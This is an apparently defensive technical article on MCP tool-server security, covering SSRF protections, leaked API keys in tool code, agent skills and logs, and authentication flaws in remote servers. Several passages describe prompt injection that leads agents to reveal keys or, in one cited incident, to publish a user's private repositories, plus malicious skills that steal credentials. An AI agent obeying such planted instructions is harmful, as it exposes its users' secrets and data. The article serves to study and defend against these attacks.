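**Outbound firewall rules** apply to the address of the actual connection, so alternate spellings of an address, redirects and DNS rebinding don't bypass them. If the operator sets them for the whole machine or container, they also cover browsers and shell commands. They also stop blind requests, because the internal service never receives them.

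The rules have to be applied close to the server, because a firewall at the edge of the company's network doesn't affect traffic between two machines inside it, or between two programs on one machine. The rules also need exceptions. If a tool legitimately uses an internal database, the rules must allow that connection, and a forged request can use it too. A server that gets its own cloud credentials from the metadata service can't simply block that service's address.

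**An egress proxy** receives the destination's name from the program, looks it up, checks the address and makes the connection. One proxy can therefore protect many tools written by different people. MCP's guidance suggests Stripe's Smokescreen proxy for clients that run on a server. The firewall must block all other outbound connections, or a program that ignores the proxy setting will connect directly.

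A proxy that doesn't filter requests can undermine the tool's address check, because it looks up the hostname itself after the check has finished. `safe_get` therefore turns proxies off. A developer using a filtering proxy would remove that setting and rely on the proxy's check. Docker documents that its fetch tool's connection-time check no longer applies when a request goes through the Docker Desktop proxy. Docker limits this route to its own domains, `docker.com` and `docker.io`.

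**A metadata service that requires a session token** protects the most valuable internal address. In version 2 of Amazon's service, a program must first send a PUT request to get a token, then include the token in a header of every later request. `fetch_page` can't do either step, because it sends only GET requests and doesn't let its caller add headers. Google's and Microsoft's clouds require a particular header instead of a token, which also blocks a plain fetch.

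These measures fail if the tool's caller can choose the request's method and headers, as in a general tool for calling web services. Amazon's customers must also turn off version 1 on machines where it is still available, because it answers plain requests. The measures don't protect other internal services.

**Narrow cloud roles** limit what stolen credentials can do. The example server needs no cloud permissions, so its operator can run it without a role, and the metadata service then has no role credentials to return. A tool that reads files from one storage area needs permission to read only that area. Narrow roles reduce the damage from forged requests that steal cloud credentials, but they don't prevent forged requests or protect an administration panel that accepts requests without a login.

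Blind SSRF, where the attacker cannot read responses, is a useful test of all four. The attacker gains nothing from a metadata service, with or without session tokens, unless the credentials leak by another route such as a log or an error message. But the attacker may still change something on another internal service. MCP's guidance warns about this in the OAuth login process, where a client sends POST requests, which often change data. Removing internal responses from a tool's output would not help, since the change has already happened. The request has to be stopped on its way out, or the internal service has to reject it.

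### What the draft and the MCP rules require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documents and Syed's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) use "must" and "should" as the IETF defines them. "Must" marks an absolute requirement, while "should" allows exceptions for a good reason. MCP's rules appear in its security guidance and in *Authorization Security Considerations*, part of the July 2026 specification.

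| Source | Applies to | Must | Should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syed | Servers that accept URLs | Test the resolved address at connection time; if they follow redirects, test each destination in the same way | Block private and other non-routable ranges; not follow redirects by default; run under outbound restrictions |
| Syed | Operators | No SSRF rule | Restrict outbound traffic; give servers the least privilege they need; monitor tool calls |
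| Model Context Protocol | Clients running on a server, when they fetch OAuth URLs | Consider SSRF and apply appropriate protections | Consider an egress proxy (addressed to operators) |
| Model Context Protocol | Clients in general, when they fetch OAuth URLs | No further SSRF rule | Require HTTPS in production; block private and reserved ranges; apply the same checks to redirects |
| Model Context Protocol | Authorization servers that fetch a client's metadata | Consider the security implications listed in a separate OAuth draft | Consider SSRF |

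Syed's draft has the stricter wording but less authority, because it is not an adopted standard and its "must" is not binding. The June version was also set to expire on 3 December 2026. Developers can still use the draft as a checklist, and it is the only one of the three documents with a rule for a URL in a tool's arguments.

MCP's binding rule for clients applies to a web-based assistant whose client runs on a company's server, but not to a desktop application. It leaves much to judgement, since it says that the appropriate protections depend on the network. Blocking private addresses is only a "should". For DNS rebinding, the guidance tells developers to "consider pinning" the result of the DNS lookup, which means connecting to the tested address, but doesn't mark this as a "must" or a "should".

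Under Syed's draft, a server must test the address but only "should" block private ranges, so a tool built for internal use could test the address against a list of permitted internal machines and still comply.

### The cost to tools with a wide reach

Blocking private addresses has very little effect on a tool that browses the public web, because public sites don't use them. Refusing redirects is more disruptive, since many ordinary sites redirect visitors from an old URL to a new one. A tool can instead follow redirects one at a time, as `safe_get` does, or return the new URL to the model, which can make another call that goes through the same check.

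The `is_public` check does not protect private services that an organisation runs on public addresses but restricts to visitors from its own network. A request from the organisation's server would pass both the address check and the service's own filter. The operator would have to block those services by name or address, or run the fetching tool on a separate network from which they don't accept requests.

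Tools that need internal services require an exception to the address check. In Docker's tool, the operator grants this exception by setting `allow_private_ips` in a configuration file. Docker warns that using this setting alone makes SSRF possible again, and strongly recommends pairing it with a list of the specific hosts or ranges the agent needs. The model can't change either setting when it makes a call.

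Yaw Labs' fetch-mcp has an `allow_private_hosts` option for each request, which is convenient for a developer who occasionally tests a local site. But if the model sets this option along with the URL, an attacker could use a planted sentence to make it set both and reach the private hosts that the check was meant to block. A server that needs such an option should take it from the operator or ask the user to approve it.

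If the user types a URL that points to their own machine or network, Codeep's `@web` can still follow redirects within that network. This lets a developer work on a local site without allowing public pages to redirect requests to it.

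## How do credentials get into tool code, and how do they leak?

Even a perfect address check would not remove the key for the paid conversion service from line 1 of the example server. The developer probably put it there because that was the quickest way to see whether the tool worked. Most other tool integrations need credentials too. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials, 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth.

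Most of these keys are bearer credentials, which the service accepts from anyone who presents them. As a key moves from place to place, more people and programs can usually see it and therefore use it.

### In the source code

In a private repository, every colleague with access can read line 1. If the author publishes the code, anyone who installs the tool can read it too, and so can bots that search public repositories for keys. Microsoft's *MCP01*, a guide to securing MCP servers on Azure, describes a fictional developer whose database password is found by such bots within hours.

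Some developers disguise the key. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an agent skill containing a secret in Base64, which writes data in ordinary characters but doesn't encrypt it, so a single command can decode it. Another skill, for collecting data from websites, included login cookies in its default settings, so everyone who ran it sent requests under the same account. Its users had little reason to notice, because the skill worked without any setup.

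Developers seem to take less care in private repositories. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl Report 2026* (2026) reports that 32.2% of internal repositories contain at least one secret, compared with 5.6% of public ones. GitGuardian sells tools for finding such secrets.

### In a configuration file

The usual advice is to move the key out of the code. In a sample JSON configuration file from the Model Context Protocol project, the entry for the local GitHub server has an `env` block with a space for the user's access token. The host reads the file, starts the server and passes it the token as an environment variable. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) advises servers that use stdio to take credentials from the environment instead of following its OAuth procedure.

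The author can now publish the code without the key, but each user has a file on their own machine that may contain the keys to every service their assistant uses. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, an article published by the security company Trend Micro in the second half of 2025, Oliveira and Fiser examined the code and documentation of 19,402 MCP servers. They found that 9,294 (48%) recommended a `.env` file, a plain-text list of environment variables. The alternative was a JSON file like the one above. Oliveira and Fiser consider both insecure because a thief can get many secrets from a single file.

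Their figure counts servers that recommend a risky way to store keys, whether or not any keys leaked. A `.env` file that never leaves the user's machine is safer than line 1, and the article's title uses "hardcoded" too broadly by including it.

However, users sometimes publish these files by accident. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 were confirmed as valid. GitGuardian partly blames popular setup guides that tell users to put keys directly into the file. Some of the other 21,891 secrets may also be valid, since many types of secret can't be tested automatically.

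### On disk

*Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, published by the security company Trail of Bits on 30 April 2025, reports that several MCP tools, including the official servers for GitLab, Postgres and Google Maps, stored long-term keys in plain text on users' machines. On macOS, Claude Desktop's configuration file had the permissions `-rw-r--r--`, which let every account on the machine read it. Backup software might also copy the file to the cloud.

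A community-built server for the design program Figma handled its token even less carefully. The user could set the token through a tool call, which put it in the conversation. The server then saved it to a file with a function that, by default, requests read and write permission for every account, though operating systems usually remove some of these permissions. If other accounts can change the file, an attacker can replace the token with one for their own Figma account, and the victim may then save confidential designs there.

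These permissions don't prove that other accounts could open the files, because an account also needs permission to enter the folders above them, and Trail of Bits lists only the files' permissions. The products may also have changed since April 2025. More fundamentally, even tight file permissions restrict users rather than programs, so malware, a package's installation script or another MCP server can usually read any file that the user can read. Ganesan describes a 2025 attack in which malicious versions of the Nx build tool collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malware used AI command-line tools it found on those machines to search for secrets.

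### On a command line

GitGuardian also found setup guides that put the key in the command that starts the server. On many systems, other accounts can list running programs with their full commands, and the shell saves typed commands in a history file. Chen and colleagues found 110 cases, across 77 skills, of keys passed in commands, process settings or URLs. Keys in URLs spread especially widely because web servers and proxies routinely log the URLs they handle.

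Programs also leave secrets in temporary files. A skill for packaging Mac applications wrote a private signing key in plain text to `/tmp`, a folder that every account on the machine can open. Anyone who copied the key before the skill deleted it could have signed software in the developer's name.

### In a log

A developer debugging a failed login may add a line that prints the key. If that line stays in the published version, the program prints the key every time the line runs. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran an automated analysis of 10,655 MCP servers and flagged 1,110 for printing or logging what appeared to be a password, key or token. One server built a request header containing an access token, then wrote all its headers to the debug log. The token appeared only when someone turned on debug logging, but people often do that just before sending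 the log to someone else for help.

On a laptop, anyone who can open the log file can read the key. A remote server may send its logs to a central system, where operations staff and perhaps an outside company that stores the logs can read the key.

Yan and colleagues define a leak too broadly in one respect. One of their three examples is a server that reads a key for Brave's search service and includes it in the header of its requests. The service uses that header to identify its customers, so the server is using the key as intended. This hardly affects the overall result, because the rule that covers such cases flagged only 43 servers.

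### In the model's context

An MCP server's log doesn't normally enter the conversation, but the result of a tool call does, including any error message it contains. If the conversion service rejected a request from the example server and the error message quoted the request, the model could receive the key.

Agent skills are more exposed because the agent runs a skill's scripts and reads whatever they print, so the output of a forgotten debugging line goes straight to the model. Chen and colleagues describe a Google Workspace skill that printed the user's access token and refresh token, the second of which can be exchanged for new access tokens.

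Once the key is in the context, the company that runs the model receives it. The host may save it in the conversation history, and Trail of Bits found that the coding assistants Cursor and Windsurf stored these histories in files that every account could read. An attacker can also use a prompt injection to tell the model to reveal the key or pass it to another tool. Microsoft warns that the key may end up in an agent's long-term memory, from which someone could extract it in a later session.

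Some integrations put keys in the context deliberately. A wrapper called Superargs lets users type keys into the chat for the model to pass on to a server. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports a scan of all 3,984 skills on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. In 283 of them (7.1%), Snyk found flaws that expose credentials, typically instructions that make the agent handle secrets in plain text:

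- An email skill told the agent to save its API key to memory and to give the user an inbox link that contained the key.
- A shopping skill told the agent to ask for card numbers and security codes, and to save the full card details for later purchases if the user agreed.
- A skill for exporting old conversations did so without removing secrets, so a key that one skill had mishandled could end up in a file made by another.

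Snyk's scan examined what the skills tell an agent to do. Its descriptions of the resulting leaks are reasonable predictions, not observations.

### A test of 17,022 agent skills

Chen and colleagues did run the skills. The marketplace SkillsMP listed 170,226 on 12 February 2026, and the researchers took a random sample of 17,022. They narrowed it down in four steps:

1. They searched the instructions and code for credential-related words and known key formats, and dropped the 8,343 skills with no match.
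2. They kept instructions that mentioned a credential close to a verb such as "send" or "log", or that resembled prompt injection or social engineering. They kept code that passed a match to a function for printing, writing files or contacting the network. This left 3,156 candidates.
3. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with the coding agent Claude Code and a set of fake credentials, marked so that any leak could be traced to the skill. Each skill had three runs on an ordinary task and three in which the material it read contained hostile instructions. The researchers flagged a skill if they saw signs of a leak in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run, which left 1,427.
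4. Three of the researchers compared each flagged skill's behaviour with its documentation. They cleared 907 skills that had sent a credential where their documentation said they would and where their function required it. The remaining 520 were confirmed cases, about 3.1% of the sample.

The researchers judged 437 of the 520 to be negligent and 83 to be malicious. The table shows when each group leaked.

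| Runs with signs of a leak | Cleared | Negligent | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two ordinary runs, no hostile runs | 907 | 181 | 11 |
| At least two ordinary runs and at least one hostile run | 0 | 19 | 72 |
| At most one ordinary run and at least one hostile run | 0 | 237 | 0 |
| Total | 907 | 437 | 83 |

Chen and colleagues found 1,371 separate issues in the negligent skills. Debug messages and similar output accounted for 1,007 of them, in 352 skills, and hardcoded credentials for 249, in 107 skills. A scanner that looks only for keys in source code would miss most of these issues, because a debugging line can expose a key that the user supplied correctly.

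The count of 107 is probably too low because the code filter did not follow a secret from the line that stores it in a variable to a later line that uses it. The example server handles its key this way on lines 1 and 6.

The malicious skills, by contrast, were written to attack the user, so better advice on handling secrets would not help. One advertised weather forecasts but read the user's credential file and sent the contents to the attacker. More than half of the 337 issues in this group were backdoors and other means of remote control. SkillsMP removed all 83 skills, but anyone who had installed one would still need to replace every key it could have read.

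### How far the claims hold

Chen and colleagues describe 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) as exploitable during normal execution, which mostly means that a credential leaked in the sandbox. The test credentials were fake, so nobody could have used them to break into an account.

In 394 skills, the credential leaked into the program's output, and from there into the agent's context. The paper suggests that an attacker could ask the agent to show the credential, but the person talking to the agent usually owns it. An outsider would need a prompt injection, access to the logs or some other way to reach it. The paper reports that 68 skills sent credentials to an attacker's address.

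"Normal execution" doesn't fit the table well either. The 237 skills in the third row leaked in at most one of their three ordinary runs, so only 283 of the 520 (54%) leaked repeatedly without hostile text. Among the negligent skills, 200 of 437 (46%) did. The paper also describes 54 skills as having a hardcoded credential but no leak at runtime, although every confirmed case had supposedly shown signs of a leak in the sandbox. It doesn't explain the discrepancy.

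Another claim is that 76.3% of the cases (397 skills) can be detected only by analysing the instructions and code together. But the study's filters flagged only 111 candidates in both, so at least 286 of the 397 were flagged from the instructions or the code alone. Reviewers may have needed both to decide whether a leak was intended, but that is a weaker claim than needing both to detect it.

The paper also links hardcoded credentials to AI coding assistants, because the commit messages for 72% of the cases mentioned a tool such as Copilot, Claude or ChatGPT. This is weak evidence without the same figure for skills that have no hardcoded credentials. People who write skills for AI agents probably use AI assistants a lot, and some messages may mention Claude only because the skill is designed for it.

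GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. This is better evidence of a link between Claude Code and leaked secrets, but it doesn't establish the cause. Claude Code users may, for instance, be newer to programming or work more often on projects that need API keys. GitGuardian cautions against treating the gap as a simple failure of the tool, since a developer still decides what to publish.

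### Environment variables and secret stores

Moving a hardcoded key to an environment variable keeps it out of the published code, but the running program can still read it. A program can usually read all its environment variables at once, and the programs it starts normally receive copies of them.

Glama's *printEnv* page shows a debugging tool, taken from a demonstration server, that returns all the server's environment variables as text. When a model calls this tool, any keys stored in those variables enter its context. The tool takes no arguments, so the server has no suspicious input to reject. Shen and colleagues list such tools among the ways to steal credentials. A tool that runs shell commands is just as risky, because a one-word command prints the same variables.

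The number of keys a program can leak depends on how many it has been given. An MCP server can leak only what is in its own environment, so a host can limit exposure by giving each server only the keys it needs. A skill's scripts typically run in the agent's environment, where one badly written skill can expose keys meant for other skills.

The MCP project's test server has a similar tool, `get-env`. According to Vibe Index, a directory of AI tools, `get-env` hides values that look like keys or passwords unless the operator changes a setting. This is a sensible default, but it might miss a password made of ordinary words.

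A secret store protects keys on disk better by keeping them encrypted and releasing them to programs that need them. Trail of Bits recommends the stores built into Windows and macOS for local servers. For cloud servers, Microsoft recommends its Azure Key Vault, which can also log each access and replace keys automatically.

Oliveira and Fiser showed how to add a secret store to existing software. Claude Desktop couldn't read keys from the Mac's keychain, so they replaced the server's start command with a script that fetched the keys and started the server with them as environment variables. The configuration file contained only placeholders, so stealing it wouldn't expose the keys, but a tool like `printEnv` in that server would still reveal them.

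For servers on Azure that use other Azure services, Microsoft prefers managed identity, in which Azure authenticates the server itself. Developers then have no stored key to publish by mistake, though an attacker may still be able to obtain temporary credentials through SSRF.

### Tokens with less power

A leaked key does less harm if it expires soon and permits very little. OAuth can provide both limits. Ganesan describes a 2025 incident in which a malicious message in a public GitHub repository caused an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository the user could reach. A token for the public repository alone would have prevented the exposure of private code, even if the agent had followed the same instructions.

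Expiry is less effective if the refresh token leaks too, as in the Google Workspace skill. Whoever holds both tokens may be able to keep obtaining new access tokens until the user or Google revokes access. According to Trail of Bits, many MCP tools still ask for long-term keys because some services don't support OAuth. Even then, a developer can often choose a key with fewer permissions or set a spending limit.

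A service can also tie a token to a private key held by the client. The client must then prove it has the key each time it uses the token, so a token copied from a log is useless on its own. Ganesan proposes this for AI agents, with the private keys in secure hardware and human approval for risky actions. The proposal, from November 2026, has no full implementation yet, so its benefits are argued for but untested.

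### Keeping the key away from the model

The model in the example never needs the conversion key. It supplies a URL and receives text, and the server adds the key on line 6. This separation works well on a remote server as long as no result or error message contains the key and no tool can read the server's files or environment.

This protection is weaker on a laptop, where an agent that can run commands as the user can often open the same files as the local server, including its configuration file. To keep the key out of reach, the user needs a separate program, running under another account or on another machine, that holds the key and adds it to approved requests. The agent can then ask this program to convert a page without getting access to the key.

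Ganesan points out that the key behind such a program is still a bearer credential, so anyone who steals it can use it. A prompt injection can also make the agent misuse the service even if the agent cannot read the key, for example by converting thousands of pages at the owner's expense. Limited permissions are therefore still useful even if the key is well hidden.

The user also needs a way to give the server a key without typing it into the chat. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, forbids servers from requesting passwords, API keys or access tokens through a form in the client. Servers must instead send the user to a web page, where the key goes to the server without passing through the client or the model. The rule covers only requests from servers, so a user can still paste a key into the chat.

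Chen and colleagues also want agent software to remove recognisable credentials from a script's output before the model reads it. This would catch many credentials printed by forgotten debugging lines, but not keys in unfamiliar formats. Microsoft treats such filtering as a secondary protection.

### Why deleting a published key isn't enough

A developer who notices line 1 in a public repository may delete it and publish the corrected file. But the old version remains in the repository's history and in any copies other people have made. The conversion service will accept the key until someone revokes it by telling the service to reject it.

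After Chen and colleagues reported the hardcoded credentials, they found the same ones in more than 50 independent forks, which are copies of a repository under other people's control. Deleting a secret from the original does not delete it from its forks. The paper says that 107 originals removed their credentials, but elsewhere it says that developers fixed 91.6% of the hardcoded cases, which would be 98 of the 107 skills. It also calls the credentials in the forks "active" without reporting whether the services still accepted them. If the owners deleted the keys from the originals without revoking them, the copies in the forks would still work.

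Many owners never revoke their keys. GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. The company attributes this to teams' fear of breaking the systems that depend on the secrets.

A team can avoid an interruption by creating a new key, switching its programs to it and then revoking the old one. If the old key is in a public repository, revoking it first and accepting the outage is safer, because bots may already have found it. The team should then check the service's records for unfamiliar use since the day the key was first published.

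Revoking the key on line 1 would stop every installed copy of the example tool from working until its author released an update and users installed it. The author could avoid this by having each user supply their own key. The published code would then contain no secret, and a user who leaked their key could revoke it without affecting anyone else.

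## Why do so many tool servers accept calls from anyone?

Even with the key removed from its code, the example server accepts calls from anyone, as do many real servers. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 7,973 live servers for *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* and found that two in five required no credentials. This is partly because MCP was first used on single machines, where servers didn't need a login.

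### From one machine to a network

The operating system creates the channel between a host and a stdio server for those two programs alone, so a stranger can't write to it and the server doesn't need to check who is calling. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) explains that client and server perform no explicit authentication in this arrangement.

A server that switches to HTTP loses this protection, and the first version of MCP put little in its place. In November 2024, the Model Context Protocol documentation described authentication as "not currently part of the core MCP specification" and let clients and servers agree on a method of their own. The Model Context Protocol's transport rules of the same date had three requirements for network servers:

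- They must check the Origin header, in which a browser names the site that a request comes from.
- They should listen only on `127.0.0.1` when they run on the user's own machine.
- They should authenticate every connection.

Only the first was binding. The Model Context Protocol's draft *Streamable HTTP* text for July 2026 repeats all three with the same "must" and "should".

### Five versions of the login rules

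Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines what that caller may do. MCP's documents use "authorization" for both, since an OAuth token can serve both purposes. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, counts five stages in the development of those rules.

In March 2025, Model Context Protocol (2025) added a framework based on OAuth 2.1. The protocol text marks authorization as OPTIONAL, although Zhou and colleagues describe it as mandatory, so the detailed rules applied only to developers who chose to support logins. The text also strongly recommended dynamic client registration, because a client can't know in advance which servers its users will want.

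In the main example from the March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, one program both issued tokens and ran the tools. Under the June 2025 version, a separate authorization server could issue the tokens. Clients had to name the MCP server when they requested a token, and the MCP server had to check that each token was meant for it.

In November 2025, Client ID Metadata Documents became the protocol's preferred way for unknown clients to identify themselves. Parecki (2025), who worked on the new rules, summarises the idea as "clients describe themselves with a URL they control". The document at that URL lists the client's name and the addresses where it can receive replies. An attacker can't add an address to a well-known application's document without controlling the application's website.

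The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol deprecates dynamic client registration. The protocol's new policy keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months, so servers can keep using dynamic registration until at least July 2027. Clients must also store each authorization server's credentials separately and never send them to another authorization server.

Authorization is still OPTIONAL in the published specification for this version of the Model Context Protocol, as it was in March 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, describes the version's release candidate as introducing OAuth 2.1 "as a requirement", but the published specification requires authorization servers to implement it without making authorization itself mandatory. A tool server that accepts calls from anyone can therefore comply with all five versions of the specification, provided it checks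 the Origin header.

New rules also take time to reach running servers. In January 2026, Stack Overflow described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November version.

### Three settings that open a server

Line 10 of the example sets only an address and a port. The library fills in whatever the developer leaves out, so the line could mean this:

```
10  server.listen(address = "0.0.0.0", port = 8000,
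11                allowed_origins = any,
12                authentication = none)
```

The server listens on an address that other machines can reach. This is often necessary, because a server in a container or on a cloud platform usually has to listen on an outside interface before anyone can use it, but it's usually a mistake on a laptop.

The second setting admits web pages. Even if the server listens only on `127.0.0.1`, a page in the user's browser can reach it by using DNS rebinding in the opposite direction from the earlier attack:

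1. The user opens a page on the attacker's domain.
2. The attacker changes the domain's address to `127.0.0.1`.
3. A script on the page sends a tool call to the same domain, and the browser delivers it to the server on the user's machine.
4. The browser still treats the destination as the page's own site, so it lets the script read the result.

The request's Origin header still contains the attacker's domain, so a server can refuse the call if it compares the header with a list of expected sites. But this check only works against requests from browsers, since any other program can omit the header or set it to any value. It can't replace authentication, the third setting.

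The protocol's official development kits left the Origin setting unsafe by default for over a year after the rule appeared. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-66416 Detail*, the Python kit didn't turn on protection against DNS rebinding by default before version 1.23.0. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) records the same default in the TypeScript kit before version 1.24.0. Both vulnerabilities have a severity of 7.6, and both entries classify them as insecure defaults (CWE-1188). They affect only HTTP servers that run on the user's machine without authentication. Developers could turn the protection on, but those who accepted the defaults broke a mandatory rule.

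### What Zhou and colleagues found

Zhou and colleagues searched FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index machines connected to the internet, for text and headers typical of MCP. They found 28,715 candidates, counting each combination of address and port once. A script then sent each candidate MCP's opening handshake and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one that wasn't an MCP server.

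| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

A server without OAuth can still block unknown callers by requiring a fixed token, although that token can leak like any other key. Figures for servers without OAuth, such as Padilla's 91.8%, therefore don't measure the share of servers that accept calls from anyone.

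The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers to see what data the servers exposed. One operator had connected a server to a company's customer database and meant it for internal use, but had left out authentication. Anyone who could connect could query over 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. The fault is now recorded as CVE-2025-61510.

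Most of the other open servers they examined looked like tests or demonstrations and didn't appear to hold sensitive data, so the 40.55% is a poor estimate of the share of servers that put someone's data at risk. The paper doesn't report how many servers they examined, so we can't calculate a rate from the one serious case. But even a demonstration server can be dangerous if one of its tools fetches any URL or runs commands.

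The survey could have missed servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks, which the search engines may not detect. It may also have counted some servers as more open than they are. As Padilla points out, the researchers didn't call any tools in this survey, and a server can answer a handshake from anyone but require a token for a tool call.

### How an unknown client logs in

OAuth is meant to prevent such open access, but it adds several steps that a server can get wrong. After the discovery process described earlier, a login with dynamic client registration continues like this:

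1. The client sends the authorization server its name and a callback address, where it wants to receive the result. It gets back a client ID.
2. The client makes up a random secret and opens the login page in the user's browser. The link contains the client ID, the callback address and a scrambled form of the secret.
3. The user logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorization server redirects the browser to the callback address with a short-lived code.
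5. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for an access token, which it then sends with every request to the MCP server.

The secret is part of a technique called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who intercepts the code in step 4 can't use it without the secret. This matters because many MCP clients run on users' own machines, where they can't keep a permanent password hidden.

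### 119 servers and 325 flaws

Zhou and colleagues tested these steps on 119 servers and found at least one flaw in every server. Their tool monitored the login traffic and sent altered requests, such as one with PKCE removed. The researchers confirmed 325 of the tool's 379 alerts by hand.

| Flaw | Servers (of 119) |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any callback address | 114 |
| The login works without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 |
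| The approval page doesn't show the callback address | 72 |
| The server accepts a callback address that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| The server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| The MCP login uses PKCE, but a second login behind it doesn't | 12 |
| An attacker can alter a callback address hidden in the data passed between two logins | 7 |
| A code works more than once | 6 |
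| The value that links a login request to its reply is missing or predictable | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the paper's total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

To exploit the most common flaw, an attacker registers a client with a callback address on their own site and sends the victim a login link. The victim sees the genuine login page and approves the request, which sends the authorization code to the attacker. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because the attacker started the login and chose the secret. The victim's best chance of noticing is an approval page that shows where the code will go. Of the 119 servers, 114 had the most common flaw and 72 lacked such a page, so at least 67 had both problems.

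One such server gave coding assistants access to an application's error reports (CVE-2026-26390). Another, which let AI tools edit documents and projects, accepted both an altered callback address and a login without PKCE. An attacker who got a victim to approve a prepared link could take over the victim's account (CVE-2025-69898). The researchers confirmed such faults using only their own accounts.

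In 81 of the 119 deployments, the MCP server also logged in to another service on the user's behalf. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* explains that this is hard to get right because the MCP server issues tokens to many clients but uses one shared client ID for all of them at the other service. Another client can then benefit from an approval the user gave for the first, unless the MCP server requests approval again for each new client and ties every login to the browser session that began it. Several servers did neither properly, so a malicious link could leak a victim's authorization code. Obsidian reported the faults in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September.

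### How 2,428 servers became 119

The 119 servers are about 5% of those that used OAuth, and they aren't a random sample. Zhou and colleagues first kept the 1,118 that advertised an address for dynamic client registration, because registering by hand with every other server would have taken too long. They then removed:

- 387 duplicates, such as several copies of one service
- 32 servers that turned out to require no authentication
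- 316 behind a company's access controls
- 207 that failed to connect or run
- 50 that didn't support registration after all
- 7 that sent back a reply without involving the user

The test excluded the 1,310 OAuth servers that didn't advertise registration. The most common flaw can only occur where registration exists, and companies that restrict access to their servers may also be more careful with the rest of the login. The finding that every tested server had a flaw therefore applies only to servers that let strangers register and complete a login.

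The selection also undermines the paper's explanation that developers choose registration by default. The paper cites as evidence that all 1,118 servers advertise registration, but the researchers had selected them for that feature. Of all 2,428 servers, 46% advertised it.

Ordinary OAuth login providers also have a high rate of flaws. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, who found at least one unaddressed threat in 97 of 100 providers. Attacks that removed or weakened PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it. The figure for the 119 MCP servers was 68%, but the two studies used different samples and tests.

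### Tokens meant for another service

A server can also be wrong to accept a valid token. Suppose an MCP server gives an assistant access to the user's calendar. Its developer could have the server forward whatever token the client sends and rely on the calendar service to reject invalid ones. The Model Context Protocol security guidance calls this token passthrough and advises against it.

Other applications may hold tokens for the same calendar. A malicious one can present its token to the MCP server and use the tools without the user's approval. The calendar service may also rely on the MCP server to check the token, in which case nobody checks whom it was meant for.

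Since June 2025, the MCP specification has forbidden servers from forwarding a client's token to other services. A server must accept only tokens that name it as the intended recipient (the "audience"), and it must obtain a separate token to call a service such as a calendar.

The software that developers rely on has been slow to follow. GCVE's *GHSA-5H2M-4Q8J-PQPJ* (2026) describes a fault in FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers. The framework's login component issued tokens for a general base address instead of the server the client had named, so a token for one server could work on another.

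KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) reports that the official TypeScript kit accepted tokens issued for other services until October 2026, sixteen months after the rule against this appeared. Developers must both install the new version and turn on the check. The project published five security advisories for the kit on the day of the fix, and three required developers to change their own code or settings.

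A server can check tokens correctly and still let one caller use another's session. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482*, before version 1.27.2 the official Python kit didn't record which caller had opened a session, so a caller who learned another client's session ID could use that session. The IDs were random, which made them harder to guess, but they could leak through logs.

### A flaw in the official Python kit

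In September 2026, the maintainers of the Python kit announced a flaw, in the same discovery process that can cause SSRF, that put the client's credentials at risk. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reports that when a client asked an MCP server where to log in, the kit didn't always check the answer. A malicious server could name the attacker's own login service, or supply details that showed the user the genuine login page but sent the client's credentials elsewhere.

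The attacker then received the code, the PKCE secret and the client secret (a long-term password that identifies the application). With these they could obtain a valid token from the real service. PKCE did not prevent this because the client sent the PKCE secret to the attacker. Cycode, the security company that reported the flaw, demonstrated the whole exchange in a test.

The maintainers rated the severity 7.5 for programs that log in without a person, and 6.5 where a user has to start the login. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain the fix. But for the two components that log in without a person, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that names the login service the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 warns about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default.

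The July 2026 rules require a client to compare the name of the login service in the reply with the name it recorded earlier. That comparison wouldn't have stopped this attack because, according to the Model Context Protocol specification, it offers no protection if the recorded name came from an unvalidated source. *MCP OAuth Metadata Credential Theft*, by a security researcher who publishes as felixbillieres, described the same kind of flaw months before the fix and noted that an existing OAuth standard already called for the missing check.

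### Careless developers or unsafe defaults?

Some of these faults are hard to blame on anyone but the developer or operator. The company with the open customer database put an internal system on the internet without a login. OAuth, not MCP, is the source of the rules that an authorization code must work only once and that a callback must match the registered address. The advice to authenticate every connection has been in MCP's documents from the start, and most of the servers in the survey asked for credentials.

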